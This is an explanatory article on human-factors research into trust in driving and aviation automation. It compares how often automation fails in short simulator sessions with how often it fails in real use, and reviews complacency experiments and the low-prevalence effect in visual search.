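# Frequent failures and short sessions in laboratory studies of trust in automation

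## What do experiments on automation trust measure, and what does a typical session look like?

Research on trust in automation, a part of human factors psychology, examines how people decide to leave a task to a machine and how well they notice its errors. The machines include autopilots, industrial controllers and cars that steer themselves. Much of the evidence comes from simulator sessions of about an hour, in which the experimenter schedules several automation failures, called *injected failures*. Volunteers have only a few minutes of uneventful use before a failure, whereas a commuter whose car steers itself may make hundreds of trips over several months without a dangerous mistake before the car fails to brake for a stopped vehicle.

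In driving, the problem arises mainly at two levels of automation. The usual reference for these levels is an engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). *Partial automation* (Level 2) steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it throughout, watching the road and correcting the system whenever it acts wrongly. *Conditional automation* (Level 3) does all of the driving within set conditions, such as dense freeway traffic, and the person at the wheel need not supervise it. They must still be ready to take over when the car signals them to, or when something in the car plainly breaks.

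### Trust, reliance and complacency

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Researchers usually measure it by asking participants for a rating. *Reliance* is the behaviour of leaving the task to the automation. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the operator acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether an operator relies on the automation.

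Suppose the commuter has partial automation and rates her trust in it at nine out of ten on Monday, but watches the road the whole way because it is raining and there are lorries on both sides. On Wednesday the car drifts towards a barrier, and her rating drops to four. On Thursday she reads a message from work for ten seconds while the car steers. A researcher with only her ratings would guess that she relied on the automation more on Monday, while one with only a recording of her eyes would guess that she trusted it more on Thursday.

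*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found a low average correlation across people, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose with reliability about twice as fast as dependence did.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 active-duty US military aviators in four trials of a simulated multitasking exercise. Automation was available for each of the four subtasks and was correct either 70 or 90 percent of the time. Aviators with a general tendency to trust technology also gave higher trust ratings after the trials, but neither measure predicted how much they used the automation. Use depended more on the type of subtask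 and on workload. Aviators under heavier workload were more likely to follow a prompt to switch the automation on. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link between trust and use, but the result fits the larger review.

*Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, by contrast, found a consistent relationship between people's trust ratings and where they looked. Its 35 participants worked on a visually demanding side task in a simulator while a highly automated car drove. The two results may be compatible, since Ranes and colleagues recorded whether the automation was on and the driving study recorded glances. Looking at the road interrupts a visual side task, so it seems plausible that trust would affect glances more readily than the decision to press a button. In any case, a trust rating cannot replace a behavioural measure until someone has checked the two against each other in the same setting.

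*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust or reliance and the automation's actual reliability. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. Calibration is hard to measure because a rating of nine out of ten has no fixed equivalent in failures per thousand miles. Experimenters can more easily check whether ratings change when reliability changes, which Lee and See call resolution. Patton and Wickens's result suggests that reliance may respond to such a change more slowly than ratings do.

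*Complacency* means checking the automation less than some standard requires, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Ranes and colleagues instead use the word for excessive trust, and researchers disagree about whether reduced checking counts as complacency before a failure has gone unnoticed. It is useful to distinguish complacency from trust because, as Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) note in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, other work can pull attention away from the automation even when trust is low. In their online survey of 475 people, attitudes to monitoring helped to predict how often respondents would check automation in imagined scenarios, beyond what a general propensity to trust machines could predict. Because the scenarios were imagined, the survey is better evidence that attitudes to monitoring differ from propensity to trust than it is of how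 people actually check.

With partial driving automation, the amount of checking needed is at least easy to state, because the driver has to supervise the whole time. Under the SAE standard, people's roles depend on what the system's design requires of them, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver.

### What papers call a failure

Researchers use the term "failure" even more loosely. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure (2024)* attributes confusion in the field to how little researchers have explained the term, which leaves it unclear which failures fairly test human performance. Papers apply it to at least four kinds of event.

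A *takeover request* is a signal from the car for the person to resume control. The car can issue one even when nothing has failed. The person may have been reading or playing a game, which conditional automation permits, and the experimenter measures how quickly and how well they respond to the alarm.

In a *silent failure*, the automation stops doing its job or does it wrongly without any signal, so the person can find out only by monitoring the road or the instruments. A takeover request hardly tests this monitoring, because a driver could ignore the road for twenty minutes and still react promptly to a loud spoken alert.

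The automation may also reach a design limit. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 highway system that relies on visible lane markings. When the markings disappear briefly, the system uses other information, such as a digital map or the vehicle ahead. When they disappear for longer, it asks the person to take over. In another SAE example, adaptive cruise control fails to keep its set distance from the car ahead in a curve, and the driver has to notice this without a warning and brake.

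A decision aid only gives advice, so its errors differ from those of automation that controls a system. An aid might warn an air traffic controller that two aircraft are on conflicting courses when they are not, or fail to warn him when they are. The controller can check other evidence, and the error does harm only if he relies on the aid. It often makes more sense to count such errors per piece of advice than per hour.

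These descriptions overlap, since some refer to the cause of an event and others to whether anyone received a warning. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an example from San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024. A Ford using hands-free partial automation struck a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph at night and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered beforehand, although another car had swerved around the Honda moments earlier. The agency found that the Ford driver was distracted by the infotainment system and relied too heavily on the automation. It also judged that the car's collision avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark. An engineer could therefore classify the crash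 as a known limit of the system, even though it was a silent failure for the driver, who received no warning.

### One session, from recruitment to the last rating

*Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with a typical session. The researchers recruited 74 university students and paid each of them $25 for about an hour. They dropped four for missing data. The remaining 70 had a mean age of 21, and all held a driving licence.

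Each student signed a consent form, filled in a demographic survey and watched a short video about the tasks. They then completed questionnaires on personality, their general tendency to trust self-driving vehicles and their initial trust in such a vehicle. Next, they tried out the automated mode in a training session. The experimenters told them to stay vigilant and take control when necessary, and warned them about possible errors, such as a missed obstacle or an unnecessary takeover request.

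The simulator was a desktop set-up with three monitors and a gaming steering wheel. A red button on the wheel started the simulated Level 3 automation. While the car drove itself, the student played Tetris on a touchscreen to the right. Every 25 seconds, a phone prompted the student to answer the question "How much do you trust the AV?" on a scale from 0 to 10. The two drives, one urban and one through a quieter area, lasted about 15 minutes each.

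Every participant met eight takeover events, four in each drive. They included deer, cyclists, roadworks and a bus that stopped suddenly. What the car did at these events depended on the group:

- In the control group, the car issued a valid takeover request at all eight.
- In the false-alarm group, four requests were valid, and the other four (the second, third, fifth and sixth) were false alarms.
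- In the miss group, the car issued four valid requests and gave no request at the second, third, fifth and sixth events.

If a student did not take over in time after a request, the simulator announced an emergency stop to prevent a collision. After the drives, the students rated their trust again, then rated 19 emotions they might feel towards automated vehicles, from "grateful" to "freaked out".

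The session had eight events in roughly 30 minutes of driving, or about 16 per hour, and four of them were errors, or about eight per hour. If the events were evenly spaced, the first error came about seven minutes into the first drive, after a single correct takeover request. A student could have given around 70 trust ratings over the full half hour. Students in the control group experienced eight failures if a correct takeover request counts as a failure, and none otherwise.

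Avetisyan and colleagues sorted the students into three profiles: 31 believers, whose trust tended to rise during the session; 23 oscillators, whose trust followed their latest experience; and 16 disbelievers, whose trust fell or stayed low. They based the profiles on the questionnaires, the ratings and each student's group, but not on takeover times or glances, so the profiles describe trust without showing how much students relied on the automation. The researchers list the simple simulator and the narrow student sample as limitations. The phone prompts to rate trust every 25 seconds also matter for research on complacency, because they remind people to think about the automation, and an ordinary commute has no such reminders.

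### Three ways in which the laboratory hour differs from the commute

The hour in the simulator and the months on the road differ in how often failures occur, how long a person uses the automation in total, and how long they use it before the first failure. An experimenter could change each of these separately, so they should not be grouped into one difference called "rare failures". Four invented schedules illustrate this.

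| Schedule | Hours of use | Failures | Failures per hour of use | Failure-free hours before the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 9 |
| C | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 9 |
| D | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 9 |

A and B differ only in when the failure comes. C has the same failure rate and initial failure-free period as B, but lasts ten times as long. D has the same length and initial failure-free period as B, but has four failures in the last hour. These comparisons do not fully separate the variables, because the number of failures equals the rate multiplied by the hours, so C also has more failures than B, and the initial failure-free period can't be longer than the whole period of use.

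Most experiments change all three together because rare failures would seldom occur in a short session. If a system failed at random once every hundred hours on average, about one participant in a hundred would see a failure in a one-hour session, and a study of 70 people would probably record one or none. Experimenters therefore inject failures, and fitting several into an hour raises the failure rate and makes the first failure come early.

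This makes it hard to interpret comparisons between the laboratory and the road. Suppose the commuter responds more slowly to her first dangerous failure than a student does to his fourth. There are three possible explanations, each concerning a different column of the table. She may have stopped expecting failures because they are rare, months of use may have worn down her habit of checking, or she may never have seen this car fail and would do much better the next time.

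The columns also interact in the driver's judgment, because she can't observe the true failure rate and can only estimate it from what has happened so far. After five hours, a driver on schedule A has seen one failure and a driver on schedule B has seen none. The driver on schedule B therefore has good reason to think her car is more reliable, although the two cars fail equally often over the full ten hours.

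## How often does automation fail in experiments, and how often in real use?

The clearest figures on session length come from takeover studies, in which a simulated car drives itself until an alarm or a hazard makes the driver take control. In *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) calculated the driving time in 91 of these experiments. Including practice, the mean was 50.9 minutes and the median was 36. The mean is higher because some studies ran for up to about three hours. Participants often had to take over several times in one session.

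*The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) reports two simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 participants, in which people had to intervene about once every three minutes, or 20 times an hour. This rate is a useful benchmark for how often automation fails in experiments. In the first experiment, each participant drove a seven-kilometre urban route four times, once manually and three times with different amounts of automation, and each drive took about 12 minutes.

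In every automated drive, the automation switched off twice as the car approached a junction. Where it controlled speed as well as steering, it slowed the car to 11 km/h, then switched off 12 to 20 metres before the lights, so the car would roll through a red light unless the driver braked. Once per drive, a pedestrian or a Dalmatian also walked into the road, and the driver had to brake or swerve. Three events in 12 minutes is 15 an hour, slightly below the rate the researchers give for the two experiments together. Participants reacted quickly to conspicuous events such as the pedestrian, but often did nothing when the automation switched off in a slow-moving car.

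De Winter and colleagues considered their own rate high and wrote that most earlier studies had used rare events, for example one per session. But one event in a 36-minute session is already 1.7 an hour, which is a high rate to call rare. It is also the lowest rate possible if every participant is to see a failure in a session of that length, so an experimenter can go lower only by lengthening the session or accepting that some participants will see no failure. The students in Avetisyan and colleagues' experiment had about 16 takeover events an hour, which is much closer to the benchmark than to this minimum.

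The failures are also similar to one another. De Winter and colleagues draw on a meta-analysis of 129 takeover studies, 96 percent of them in simulators. For 93 percent of the takeover times, the participant had received a takeover request. Kanaan and Donmez (2024) sorted the failures in driving automation studies by mechanism and put 82 of 93 in a single class, in which the automation changes its behavior in a way the person does not expect or cannot see. Only two studies used what they call systemic failures, such as a sensor that stops working while the rest of the system continues toward its goal without detecting the fault.

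### Partial automation in heavy traffic

Cars on sale today can need correcting about as often as a simulated one. In *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), the American motoring organisation AAA tested five partially automated cars on freeways around Los Angeles over five weekdays in October 2024. Six drivers rotated between the cars. They pressed a button whenever the system switched itself off or drove in a way they judged abnormal or unsafe, then described the event aloud for the recording.

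In 80.9 hours and 1,708 miles they logged 533 notable events, one every 9.1 minutes. They intervened in 451 of them, or 5.6 times an hour. The events varied a good deal in how much they mattered:

- The system responded badly to another vehicle cutting in 199 times, and drivers intervened in 179 of these cases.
- It kept poorly to its lane 151 times. Some of these events were small deviations from the centre, and in others the car steered out of its lane towards other vehicles.
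- It failed to move off again after stopping 71 times. Drivers had to intervene every time, but a car that stays put in a traffic jam is mostly a nuisance.
- Lane centring, adaptive cruise control or both switched off 57 times.
- It slowed too little for traffic ahead 43 times, and 12 events fitted none of these descriptions.

Many of these events were probably silent failures. A system that brakes too late for a car cutting in has usually not detected a problem, so it doesn't alert the driver. AAA found that even when a system did signal that it was switching off, drivers could miss the icon or sound, particularly if they were watching the road.

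Drivers intervened every 7.9 minutes in the three cars that required hands on the wheel, and every 23.8 minutes in the two hands-off cars, which work only on roads the manufacturer has mapped. Notable events in the hands-off cars came every 20.1 minutes. AAA did not include in these counts the 126 times in 32.2 hours that the hands-off systems told drivers to put their hands back on the wheel while the steering and speed control kept working. Together, notable events and these prompts came about every nine minutes.

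AAA measured these rates in dense traffic, at an average of 21 mph, and they would probably be lower per hour on an open road with few vehicles cutting in. It used the closest following distance in four of the cars because longer gaps had led to even more cut-ins during trial drives. It also told the drivers to leave the automation on whenever that was safe, which owners don't have to do.

For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's partial automation. Many described switching it off because they expected it to fail, for instance in bad weather or near roadworks. Drivers who do this experience fewer failures than a test driver would in the same car. But counting their takeovers could make the system look less reliable than it is, because they sometimes take over when it would not have failed.

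### Test vehicles, crashes and aircraft

For more advanced automation, the longest public record comes from California. Companies that test vehicles at Level 3 or above on the state's roads have had to report each *disengagement*, in which a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or some other concern. The companies report miles rather than hours, so comparing their figures with simulator results requires assuming a speed. The hourly rates below assume 20 mph, which is close to the average in AAA's traffic, and would be three times as high at 60 mph.

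*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, reports an early total of 159,840 disengagements in 3.67 million miles between September 2014 and November 2018. That is 4.35 per 100 miles, or roughly one every 69 minutes. Two companies reported about 147,000 of the disengagements, so the average mainly reflects their test programmes.

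By 2023 the total had fallen to 6,562 disengagements, and Apple reported almost half of them. According to The Robot Report, test vehicles drove 5.8 million miles with a safety driver in that reporting year, which works out at one disengagement per 884 miles, or about 44 hours. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) covers the year to November 2025. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go...*, a summary of the company figures by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, gives one disengagement per 646 miles for Nuro, per 19,234 for Waymo and per 60,682 for Zoox. Those distances work out at about 32, 960 and 3,000 hours of driving.

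The California DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Each company sets its own definition of a reportable disengagement. According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo simulates what would have happened without the safety driver and leaves out the cases in which nothing bad would have followed. Elsewhere, safety drivers were instructed to take over if they had any doubt, and in 2022 and 2023 they initiated between 84 and 89 percent of all disengagements. One company's figure may therefore include many precautionary takeovers that another company would have left out after simulation.

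The reports also exclude partial automation and any operation under a deployment permit, so they don't cover the systems that most drivers can buy. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. In its statement of reasons, California DMV explains that stakeholders wanted system failures counted instead of disengagements, because companies were otherwise likely to report many routine deactivations with no bearing on safety.

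Crashes are rarer still. The California test vehicles had 124 between 2014 and 2018, or one per 29,600 miles, which is about 1,480 hours at 20 mph. A crash rate is a poor substitute for a failure rate, since another motorist may cause the crash and a safety driver may prevent one after the automation has failed. Crash rates also depend on what gets reported. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, notes that around half of all crashes go unreported, whereas until 2025 federal rules made self-driving companies log incidents as small as scraping the underside of the car on the way into a parking lot. For privately owned cars with partial automation, crash reports also omit the failures that drivers caught in time, which would have to be counted to calculate how often such a system fails dangerously.

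The most extreme figure comes from aviation, where Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe operators of systems that fail once in every 10 million hours of use. A pilot who flew 1,000 hours a year for 30 years would have a 0.3 percent chance of meeting one such failure. Gouraud and colleagues take the figure from earlier literature and use it to describe ultra-reliable systems in general, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

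A count of equipment failures also leaves out accidents in which the equipment worked as it was set. Before the crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France, the pilots had selected the wrong units for the descent, and the aircraft came down far more steeply than they expected. A monitoring pilot needs to notice this kind of event.

### The rates side by side

The *inflation factor* is the rate of events in the laboratory divided by the rate in real use. The table gives two factors for each type of event. The first uses the laboratory rate in the 2016 driving experiments, 20 events an hour. The second uses 1.7 events an hour, the rate when a session of median length has one event.

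| Event in real use | Source | Events per hour | Factor for 20 an hour | Factor for 1.7 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable events, partial automation in heavy traffic | AAA | 6.6 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Interventions, hands-on systems | AAA | 7.6 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Interventions, hands-off systems | AAA | 2.5 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Lane centring or cruise control switches off | AAA | 0.7 | 28 | 2.4 |
| Disengagements of test vehicles, 2014–2018 | Khan and colleagues | 0.87 | 23 | 1.9 |
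| Disengagements of test vehicles, 2023 | Khan and colleagues, The Robot Report | 0.023 | 880 | 74 |
| Disengagements at three companies, 2025 | Consumer Watchdog | 0.031 to 0.00033 | 650 to 61,000 | 54 to 5,100 |
| Crashes of test vehicles, 2014–2018 | Khan and colleagues | 0.00068 | 30,000 | 2,500 |
| Failures of ultra-reliable systems | Gouraud and colleagues | 0.0000001 | 200 million | 17 million |

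For everyday corrections to partial automation, the laboratory rate is close to the rate in real use. An experiment with one event per session even has fewer events per hour than AAA's drivers met in traffic. This supports de Winter and colleagues, who justified scheduling so many events in 2016 by saying that cars with driving automation often reach their limits and need almost constant supervision. A researcher studying how people cope with a lane-keeping system that wanders every few minutes can reproduce its failure rate in an hour.

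Dangerous failures are far more frequent in experiments than in real use, and no plausible assumption about driving speed would close the gap. Assuming 60 mph instead of 20 only lowers the factor for test-vehicle crashes from 30,000 to 10,000.

The factors are cruder than they look, because a single laboratory rate can mix several kinds of event. In the first of the 2016 experiments, the automation switched off at junctions twice per drive, or ten times an hour. That is about 14 times as often as AAA's cars lost lane centring or cruise control. The pedestrian or dog appeared five times an hour, and the nearest real rate in the table is that of crashes, which makes the factor about 7,400. So the same 12 minutes exaggerated one kind of event by about ten times and another by several thousand. (A pedestrian in the road need not end in a crash, so the second comparison is only a rough guide.)

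Some silent failures are common. If the commuter drives a hands-off car for 100 hours in traffic like that around Los Angeles, she will intervene about 250 times at AAA's rate, often without any warning from the car. Her months of use are uneventful only in that nothing terrible has happened. She has probably never seen a failure like the one in San Antonio, where a car with hands-free automation drove into a stationary vehicle at highway speed.

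All those small corrections might keep her watching the road, but they might also teach her that this car's mistakes are always mild and leave her plenty of time. In a simulator session where every failure is a near-collision, participants can't learn to expect mild mistakes, but they also lose any protection that minor failures might offer by keeping them attentive.

A driver may also learn where the failures happen. AAA found that hands-off systems often prompted drivers to put their hands on the wheel where lane markings had worn away or where the road curved at higher speeds. On a fixed commute, she would pass the same faded markings every morning. An hourly average doesn't show this pattern, and two drivers with the same average could have very different chances of predicting the next failure.

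### Why experimenters schedule so many failures

A participant who meets one silent failure either notices it in time or does not. His score is therefore 0 or 100 percent, which says very little about how often he would miss such failures in general. Suppose he really misses a proportion *p* of them, and each failure is independent of the others. The standard error of an estimate from *n* failures, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is then

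√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a person misses 30 percent of automation failures, the standard error of their measured miss rate is 46 percentage points after one failure, 23 after four and 14 after ten. Similarly, if their reaction times have a standard deviation of one second, the average of four has a standard error of half a second.

An experimenter who needs only a group average can show each participant one failure and recruit more people. But comparing individuals, or two displays that the same person tries in turn, requires several responses from each participant. Collecting four responses per participant would take about 177 hours of driving at the 2023 disengagement rate, and 40 million hours at the rate Gouraud and colleagues give for ultra-reliable systems.

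But the formula depends on the failures being independent, and a participant who has just watched the automation fail is likely to expect another failure. De Winter and colleagues report that people take over faster as an experiment goes on, because they learn the task and form expectations. Ten responses from one person may therefore give a precise average over ten slightly different states of readiness, but not a good estimate of how that person would have responded to the first failure after a long period without any.

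### Convenience, and the case for the defence

De Winter and colleagues argue that researchers repeat the standard takeover study largely because it is convenient. Most universities cannot test real automated vehicles, but with a simple simulator and a group of students, researchers can reliably collect braking and steering times suitable for statistical analysis.

They mainly criticise the *time budget*, the time between the takeover request and the hazard, rather than the number of failures. Researchers usually set it at five to seven seconds. With less time, some participants crash and leave unusable data. With much more, participants respond at such different moments that the effects of the experimental conditions are hard to see. With about seven seconds, everyone faces an exciting manoeuvre that most can complete.

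They doubt that a real car could give seven seconds of warning. At 120 km/h, it would have to detect the hazard 233 metres ahead. A car that could do so reliably, they argue, should also be able to brake or steer round the hazard by itself, and it is unclear why it would hand a potentially lethal situation to a person who is reading. They add that safety drivers in test vehicles usually step in before the automation has recognised a problem, citing a finding that humans initiated three-quarters of 159,840 disengagements in California. But Khan and colleagues explain that this proportion comes from a subset of 5,731. The later reports, in which humans initiated 84 to 89 percent of disengagements, support the point better.

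De Winter and colleagues answer objections from reviewers and other colleagues, including one that cars may issue takeover requests more dependably as the technology improves. They reply that drivers cannot rely on the requests unless the car produces them perfectly, and that a car able to do this could just as well drive itself. The second claim seems too strong, because recognising that roadworks have closed a lane can be much easier than finding a safe way past them. The three researchers themselves accept that a car's map might show roadworks or a motorway exit early enough for the car to give 20 seconds' notice or more.

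Testing whether seven seconds is enough still seems useful, since someone has to choose a time budget for any car that issues takeover requests. But hundreds of experiments have covered a narrow range of budgets, and very few have tried more than 15 seconds, although longer budgets are realistic and probably necessary. Kanaan and Donmez list convenience as one possible cause of the similarity between experiments. They add that researchers may lack the money to build realistic failures or be unsure how new systems will fail, and that some research questions don't require a variety of failures.

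The critics' objection that matters most for complacency is that the field needs more takeover research if too few experiments have studied drowsy drivers. De Winter and colleagues reply that several teams have already kept people driving for one and a half to three hours, and that these participants became fatigued but could still take over quickly. People also get faster with each takeover they practise, so repeated takeovers can mask the slowing that a long drive is supposed to produce. De Winter and colleagues suggest that researchers studying accidents caused by fatigue may have to record people driving their own cars instead of using a simulator.

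## Do people miss more failures when failures are rare?

People often miss silent failures that occur only once or twice in a session, but it is less clear that rarity is the reason. To show that, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same task for the same length of time and change only the failure rate. Most of the well-known experiments also changed something else or had no group with frequent failures for comparison. Their participants may have missed failures because they had been watching for a long time or were busy with other work.

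### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the experiment that much later work responds to. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described the set-up in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy. Twenty-four adults did three flight tasks at once on a computer screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the middle of a window, moved fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level, and monitored four gauges of temperature and pressure. Each gauge's pointer normally wavered around the centre of the scale, and a shift away from the centre indicated a malfunction.

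An automated system monitored the gauges. When it detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the shifted pointer and press the right key. If the participant didn't respond in time, the fault disappeared with no indication that they had missed it.

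Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. Under constant high reliability, the automation caught 14 of them (87.5 percent) and left two to the participant, or 12 silent failures an hour. Under constant low reliability, it caught nine (56.25 percent) and left seven, or 42 an hour. For the other participants, the automation alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. All participants completed four half-hour sessions, and the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes.

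Participants with constant reliability detected 33 percent of the automation's failures, compared with 82 percent for those with variable reliability. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. After the automation shut down completely, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up. The groups tracked the target and managed the fuel about equally well, so the variable-reliability group did not detect more failures by neglecting those tasks.

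This large difference concerns how consistent the automation was. Participants who faced 42 failures an hour did not detect a significantly larger share of them than participants who faced 12, which Parasuraman and colleagues called somewhat surprising. If they divided the 24 people evenly, each of the two constant-reliability subgroups had only six members, too few to rule out a moderate difference. May and colleagues (1993) also varied reliability and did find that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then these people did worse than those who monitored without automation.

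The researchers had predicted that the automation's consistency would matter. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that a person who repeatedly encounters a device in the same way forms a view of it early and stops revising that view. Automation that performed well for ten minutes and poorly for the next ten gave people a reason to keep revising theirs.

Critics objected that the automation failed too often. Even the better version missed one malfunction in eight, and no airline would accept a cockpit system that unreliable. The results could mislead in either direction. People might check far less when automation almost never fails, and the experiment would then understate the problem. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could do harm even at reliabilities between 99 and 100 percent. But the low detection rate might also occur only on a crowded screen where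 small faults come and go every few minutes.

The automation probably also seemed better to participants than it was, because they could not count the failures they missed. Before the shutdown, a participant whose automation had constant high reliability faced 160 malfunctions, of which the automation caught 140. If he noticed a third of the other 20, he saw about seven failures, and would have thought the automation missed fewer than one malfunction in 20.

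### Experiments with one or two failures

One reply to the critics was to make the automation fail only once. In Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), one group did all three flight tasks at once for 30 minutes, and the automation failed once, on the engine gauges. About half of the group missed the failure. They did worse than people who had to spot engine malfunctions manually, so the gauges were not too hard to read.

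Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, got a lower score with a different task. Their 73 participants spent 40 minutes supervising three automated search feeds, which worked perfectly except for one missed target and one false alarm. Only 34 percent correctly identified the miss, while 67 percent identified the false alarm. Part of the difference may be that a false alarm puts something on the screen to question, whereas a miss leaves the display looking normal. Trust fell among participants who detected the failures and rose among those who did not, for whom the automation had appeared to work perfectly.

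Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, reported two studies from Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching displays for failures, and in the second study they had to detect a single automation failure over three sessions. They monitored worse when the system was more reliable, and their monitoring of highly reliable systems kept declining as they gained experience. Because the researchers varied reliability, this result points towards an effect of rarity. Trust also rose with reliability, and people who reported more trust monitored worse overall. But Bailey did not assign people to levels of trust, so this correlation cannot establish that trust caused the poor monitoring.

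An early driving experiment had a similar result, but it is harder to interpret. De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999), in *Driver behavior in an emergency situation in the automated highway system*, tested 20 people in a simulated car that drove itself in a platoon. The automation then failed, and unless the driver took over speed control, the car ended up 0.1 metres behind the one in front. Half of the drivers took over, though with 20 people the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent. Participants rated this emergency as the riskiest part of the experiment, so some of those who did nothing had probably noticed the problem. They may have expected the automation to recover, or not known whether they were supposed to act. An experimenter who recorded only braking would count them as having missed the failure.

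Ten years earlier, Thackray and Touchstone (1989), of the US Federal Aviation Administration, had looked for complacency and found very little. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, 40 students watched a simulated radar screen with 16 aircraft for two hours. They had to spot pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half of the students had a computer aid that pointed out such pairs, but it missed two of the 24, one early in the session and one near the end.

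The students with the aid detected 35 of the 40 conflicts that it missed (20 students with two each), and those without it detected 36 of the same 40. But the aid slowed students down at its first failure, when they took 28.2 seconds on average to find the conflict, compared with 14.1 seconds without it. Near the end, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, which did not differ significantly.

This null result depends partly on the time limit. A conflict stayed on the radar screen for 90 seconds, while a shifted pointer in the 1993 experiment lasted ten. Someone who needed 28 seconds would have succeeded in the first task but missed the failure in the second. The Ford in the San Antonio crash was travelling at 74.7 mph, and at that speed a car covers more than 900 metres in 28 seconds.

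Thackray and Touchstone suggested another reason for their result. They had told the students who had the aid that backing it up was an important part of their job, and students in their laboratory tended to take such roles seriously. They doubted that a two-hour session could show what would happen with systems that very rarely fail, and thought definitive answers might require long field studies.

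The table lists the failure rates beside the results. For the single-failure experiments, the rate is one failure divided by the length of the session.

| Experiment | Automation failures per hour | What else people had to do | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, constant reliability | 12 or 42 | Tracking and fuel management | 67% |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, variable reliability | 12 and 42 in turn | Tracking and fuel management | 18% |
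| Molloy and Parasuraman, all three tasks | 2 | Tracking and fuel management | About half |
| Sibley and colleagues, missed target | 1.5 | Watch the other search feeds | 66% |
| Sibley and colleagues, false alarm | 1.5 | Watch the other search feeds | 33% |
| Thackray and Touchstone, with the aid | 1 | Respond to lost altitude readings | 12.5% |

Across these experiments, people did not miss more failures where failures were rarer, and they missed the fewest where the failure rate was lowest. But the tasks differ so much that the table can't show whether rarity has an effect within any one task. It does show that the task can matter more than a tenfold change in the failure rate.

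### Rare targets in visual search

Psychologists who study visual search have isolated the effect of rarity more successfully, because they can show people the same kind of picture hundreds of times and change only how often it contains a target. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did. Researchers call this increase in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

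Some of these misses are slips. A person who has answered "nothing there" to dozens of pictures in a row gets faster and faster, and may press the key just as the target comes into view. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people take back their last answer, and the effect of rarity largely disappeared. Later work with harder pictures found that the effect could remain even when people could correct their answers.

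The effect also occurs among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added mammograms with known cancers to a clinic's ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. Readers missed 30 percent of these cancers, but only 12 percent when they saw the same cases in a session where half of the mammograms showed cancer. Of these results, this is probably the closest to supervising automation that seldom fails, because the readers were experts doing their normal work. But a radiologist has to judge every image, while a driver can stop looking altogether because nobody asks her every few seconds whether the automation is working.

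When failures are rare, people may miss more of them because they look less carefully or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by checking how often people report a failure when nothing is wrong, since demanding stronger evidence should reduce false reports as well as correct ones.

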